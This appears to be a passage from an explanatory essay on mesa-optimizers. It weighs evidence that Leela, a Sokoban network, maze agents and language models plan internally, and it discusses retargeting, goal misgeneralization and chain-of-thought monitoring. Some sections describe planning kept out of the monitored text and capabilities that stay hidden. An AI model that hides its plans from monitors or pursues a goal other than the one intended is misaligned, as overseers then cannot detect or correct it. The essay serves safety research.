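The Sokoban agent and Leela don't meet these assumptions. Each has a single kind of goal, and both games have moves that can't be undone, such as captures in chess. Language-model agents accept many goals, but nobody has shown that they come within a fixed margin of the best possible result on all of them.

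Even if an agent meets every assumption, the theorem covers only the information in its choices, not how it makes them. An agent could choose its actions from a huge table that lists the best action for every goal and situation. A planner could have filled in the table beforehand, using an accurate model of the environment. A researcher could then recover that model by offering the agent bets, even though the agent only looks up entries, without representing future steps or comparing alternatives. A network might store part of such a table in its weights as learned rules, so researchers still have to examine its activations to find out whether it plans.

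## Do these results show optimization moving into the weights?

In one sense they do, because the network now does work that a hand-written program used to do during the game. Leela's policy head learns to reproduce the results of a search that visits hundreds of positions, and on most puzzles it finds the right answer in one forward pass. But a network can do this work without running a search itself, and the safety concern is mainly about networks that search for something. The strongest claim that a network runs its own search is about the Sokoban network.

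### The definition in four parts

The definition of a mesa-optimizer from Hubinger and colleagues combines four conditions, and a network can meet some of them without the others:

- Options: the network represents at least two alternatives for the same situation, such as two moves, routes or words.
- Search: it develops these alternatives and can drop one because of where it leads.
- Objective: something inside the network explicitly represents what makes an outcome good.
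- Selection: the network outputs an alternative because it did best on that objective.

In the table, "partly shown" means that the evidence covers only part of the condition or has another plausible explanation. "Not shown" means that relevant experiments did not establish the condition, and "untested" means that none of the experiments described so far bears on it. The table includes Leela's full engine for comparison because anyone can read its search and objective in the code.

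| System | Options | Search | Objective | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's full engine | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Leela's network alone | Partly shown | Not shown | Untested | Not shown |
| Sokoban network, DRC(3,3) | Shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Partly shown |
| Small transformers that find paths in graphs | Shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Partly shown |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing couplets | Shown | Untested | Untested | Untested |
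| Reasoning models, apart from their written text | Untested | Not shown | Not shown | Untested |
| Language-model agents in grids and shops | Partly shown | Untested | Partly shown | Not shown |

Some of these marks are debatable. Language-model agents get "partly shown" for the objective because probes can decode the value of each move and the agent's choice depends on the goal location encoded in its activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested the second point by patching gpt-oss-20b with activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Patching across all layers always changed the model's action. But replacing activations in every layer is almost the same as changing the prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how the model uses the goal.

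Xu and colleagues looked for answers that reasoning models had worked out before writing them down. In long calculations, they found none until the last step. These models may still search in their chain of thought, by trying one approach, rejecting it and trying another, but that search would be in readable text.

### The case for yes

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* says it "answers, in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The word "agentic" distinguishes this claim from an earlier one. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers can fit a linear regression to the examples in their prompt, and so minimize an error during the forward pass. That would be a kind of optimization, but it doesn't involve choosing actions to reach a goal.

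The Sokoban claim is based on the network's planning process and on a comparison between its path channels and action values. A high number in the "box right" channel works somewhat like a high value for pushing the box right from that square, with targets as the source of rewards and obstacles as the source of penalties.

This resembles value iteration, a standard planning algorithm. Value iteration repeatedly updates the value of each square $s$ using the values of the squares next to it:

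$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\,\bigl[r(s,a) + \gamma V(s_a)\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for action $a$, $s_a$ is the square it leads to, and $\gamma$ is the discount. The value of the goal spreads outward by one square per round, much as activity spreads from a Sokoban target. If the path channels hold a rough version of $V$, the network has an objective as well as options and a search, and it uses that objective to select among the options.

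The researchers analyzed only one network in detail, but they found the same kernels and winner-takes-all mechanism in four others that they trained independently, so the result doesn't depend on one training run.

Leela's training is evidence that optimization moves into the weights in a different sense. The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, and training shifts the policy head towards those choices. Whatever the network does internally, its weights now hold much of what the search used to work out in each game.

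### Answers without the search

A program can reproduce a search's answers without searching. Suppose a calculator finds square roots by making a guess and improving it over several rounds. A programmer could record its answers and fit a curve to them, and the curve would give nearly the same results without guessing or improving. Leela's training also fits a function to a search's results, so we can't tell from strong play whether the function contains a search.

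The look-ahead experiments show that Leela does more than match a position to a stored move, because its choice depends on squares that matter only later in the line. But its failures are hard to reconcile with reliable search. Of its forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. Sandmann and colleagues point out that a single step of reliable look-ahead should be enough to solve these.

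Missing mates in two doesn't rule out search in Leela. People who calculate miss them too, and the definition doesn't specify how good the search must be. But evidence for search would still have to come from inside the network, and so far that evidence shows look-ahead along one or two lines.

### Where is the Sokoban network's objective?

The evidence for search is stronger in the DRC, so the argument there is mainly about its objective. The critic's estimate of reward can't guide the routes, since it doesn't feed back into the layers that find them. Value iteration would also give a shorter route a higher value, because it takes fewer steps. The DRC apparently has no such value, and it favors short routes only because they usually connect first. It could therefore find routes without representing an objective, just as water flows downhill around obstacles without representing the lowest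 point.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* treats the missing step cost as a harmless difference between the learned objective and the training reward. This is reasonable, because a mesa-objective doesn't have to match the reward. Training keeps whatever works on the training levels, where it makes little difference whether the objective favors short routes or the network just finds them sooner. The objective can also be very simple, as it is in breadth-first search.

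But if such a simple objective is enough, very modest systems also count as optimizers. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes its network as technically an optimizer. The small transformers that find paths in graphs arguably qualify too, though their goal is just a node named in the prompt. None of these networks has anything like a goal of its own that it could pursue outside its puzzle.

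Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "explicitly" means. The DRC is a mesa-optimizer for box routes if an objective can consist of weights that make activity start at targets and die out at walls. Under a stricter reading, the objective has to be a separate representation that the search uses, and nobody has shown that the DRC has one. The paper's stronger wording goes beyond this evidence, as do the slides in which Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

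### Retargeting as a test

One way to make the dispute more concrete is to try to change the objective. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed doing this to make AI systems safe, and called it retargeting the search. He assumed that an advanced system contains a search process that can work towards different goals, and that it represents the things people care about, such as what its user intends, in a form that researchers can find. They would then:

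1. Find the system's representation of the goal they want it to have.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process so that it works towards that goal.

If this worked, the goal that training had produced wouldn't matter, because the researchers would set the goal directly. They would still have to choose the right one. Wentworth didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

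The same idea gives a test for an explicit objective. If a network's objective is separate from its search, replacing the objective should make the same search optimize for something else.

Leela's full engine would pass, though not easily. If a programmer replaced the estimated chance of winning with the number of pawns the player keeps, the tree search would start to look for moves that keep pawns. But the policy head would still suggest moves that are good for winning. Suppose it gives an attacking move a probability of 60% and the best pawn-keeping move 1%. If the search treats the two as equally good so far, the rule given earlier makes it try the attacking move about 60 times before it first tries the other, because the attacking move's probability is 60 times as high.

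A commenter on Wentworth's post raised this objection with Stockfish as the example. Its search relies on specialised shortcuts for winning, and most of them would be useless for maximizing pawns. Another commenter argued that the same will be true of trained networks in general, because they don't have enough compute to search blindly. A network with $10^{15}$ operations available can't consider $10^{100}$ plans. If it compares ten plans, or even a million, most of the selection happens when it decides which plans to generate, and changing the final comparison may not change which plans it generates.

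Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance, ignoring walls, is a useful estimate for any start and destination. He added that people constantly redirect their own planning. For example, a colleague of his had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, and on another occasion ship books abroad by Christmas. He accepted that specialised systems will often be more efficient, but argued that most of the danger comes from general ones. The commenter who had brought up how much computation search takes came to think that a retargetable design was plausible, but still expected real systems to depend more on what they had learned about their training domains.

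The Sokoban network seems to have both kinds of shortcut. The kernels that extend a path encode how boxes move, which would be useful for any destination, while the weights that start paths at the marked targets help only with the original goal.

Taufeeque and colleagues came close to testing retargeting in a 2024 experiment. They trained a probe for the next target and used it to change the network's activations. The agent's actions changed to match only 4.6% of the time on average and 13.2% at best, far less often than with the probe for box directions. The low rates may reflect the probe's weakness more than the network's workings, because the probe's F1 score was only 54.3%.

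Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, had more success with an agent that learned to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. About halfway through the network, they found that 11 of the 128 channels mark where the cheese is. When they changed just one of the 32,768 activations there, setting a high value for another location in one of these channels, the agent often went to that location instead.

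Editing the channels gave the researchers only partial control over the agent. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, they tried to send the agent to each square in turn and calculated the average probability it gave to each step of the direct path. This average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track its location.

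Even complete control of this kind wouldn't pass the test, because the edit makes the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else but doesn't change its goal of reaching the cheese. Patching a moved goal into a language model has the same limitation. Mini and colleagues also didn't show that their network searches, and it might approach the cheese by following simple local rules.

The DRC would clearly pass this test if an edit made it push boxes into corners, for example, and plan those pushes as well as it plans the usual ones. None of these studies has done anything like this. Jenner thinks it's quite unlikely that Leela contains a retargetable search, though his team didn't specifically look for one. A successful edit would be much better evidence than a resemblance to action values, but a failed one wouldn't settle the matter, because a network could represent its objective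 in a form that is hard to replace.

### How much does the evidence support?

People who argue about mesa-optimizers can have different claims in mind. The most modest is that some networks use look-ahead alongside many heuristics. The evidence from Leela is enough to support this claim, at least in difficult tactical positions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyme planning supports a similar claim about language models.

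Saying that a network contains a planner for one domain is a stronger claim. It is justified for the DRC, although the DRC's planner is limited even within Sokoban because it mostly works box by box.

None of these results shows that training has produced a general optimizer with its own goal, which is the claim that matters most for safety. Such a network could apply the same search to many kinds of problem in pursuit of an objective that nobody chose. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world, and kernels that encode how boxes move on a grid don't generalize that way.

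Language models are the most plausible place to look for a general optimizer because they work on many kinds of problems, but the evidence about their internal planning is the thinnest. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal as an unresolved question.

### Goals that differ from the training reward

Hubinger and colleagues divide the problem of giving an AI system the right goal into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches what the designers want. Inner alignment means making sure a mesa-optimizer's objective matches the training objective.

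The cheese-seeking network has a more serious mismatch than the DRC. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner instead.

Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two. Three distances, including the one from the decision point to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. They conclude that the network pursues more than one goal and that the maze's layout affects which one it follows.

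So a network can learn the wrong goal even if nobody has shown that it searches. Hubinger and colleagues allowed for this in a footnote, saying it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. The dispute about the DRC therefore matters less for safety than it first appears. An agent that follows heuristics towards the wrong goal can already do damage. Search would make the problem worse, because a planner can find new ways to reach that goal where learned heuristics would fail.

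Tests on the training levels can't detect such a mismatch if the two goals lead to the same behaviour there, so researchers have to test the agent in new situations or look inside it. *Pacing Outside the Box* describes a long-term plan to detect mesa-optimizers automatically, understand their goals, and modify those goals or the planning itself. The work so far is a largely manual analysis of one small type of network.

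### Planning that never appears in text

Developers can monitor a reasoning model by reading its chain of thought, but this fails if the important planning happens only in the activations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect that the most dangerous plans will appear in the text. In a standard transformer, information moves upward through the layers, and the results of the last layers can return to the first layers only as a written token. A long series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, would probably require such long reasoning.

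The results on language models are mostly consistent with this. The unwritten plans that researchers have found concern a rhyme, a few upcoming words or a rough guess at an answer. Even a short unwritten plan could matter. In the grid-world study of gpt-oss-20b, the model's choice of move had typically settled hundreds of tokens before it appeared in the text, so a monitor that waited for the written move would have detected the choice late.

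The argument also depends on the architecture. The Sokoban network keeps its whole plan in its activations. A language model with the same kind of recurrent memory could do long calculations without putting them into words. Developers also cannot count on AI systems staying as easy to monitor as they are now. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

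Sandmann and colleagues connect Leela's overridden solutions to a related problem, hidden capabilities, which a model has internally but doesn't show in its behaviour. These could appear when the inputs change or when someone tries to bring them out. A developer who tested only the outputs would underestimate what such a model could do.

### "Only mildly useful"

Jenner wrote that the chess results were scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety", though he said his co-authors might not share this view. He attributed about 35% of his motivation to gaining practice in understanding complex algorithms inside networks, about 10% to getting a real example of learned search to study, and another 10% to finding out whether such search arises naturally. Much of the rest was that the project seemed fun and interesting.

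He gave the low rating mainly because the usual safety arguments concern search with a compact, explicit objective, and he had never expected to find that kind of search in Leela. He also doubted that a vague understanding of a network's algorithm would be directly useful for safety.

One commenter thought Jenner was underrating the work, because researchers who could read the future actions behind an advanced AI's current choice might be able to tell whether it was planning a coup, even if they never found an explicit objective. Jenner agreed that he might have put too much weight on explicit objectives, but he saw several obstacles. Chess has simple rules and clearly defined positions, and it rewards look-ahead more than many other tasks. Researchers can also use stronger chess engines to find the correct line, so they have a good idea of what Leela should be considering. With an AI acting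 in the real world, they might not have a single example where they knew for certain why it did something.

In Sokoban, a limited version of the commenter's idea already works. Probes can predict many of the agent's box moves far in advance. Researchers used the agent's later moves as labels to train them, so they didn't need to know its reasons. But this method provides labels only for things the agent has done. An AI that had never attempted a coup would provide no examples of one, so the probe would have to recognise a kind of plan that was missing from its training data.

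Jenner used a simpler case to show how far the chess results are from this kind of application. He didn't think his team's results could show whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing some other objective that usually goes along with winning, although he was reasonably optimistic that a lot more work on Leela could.
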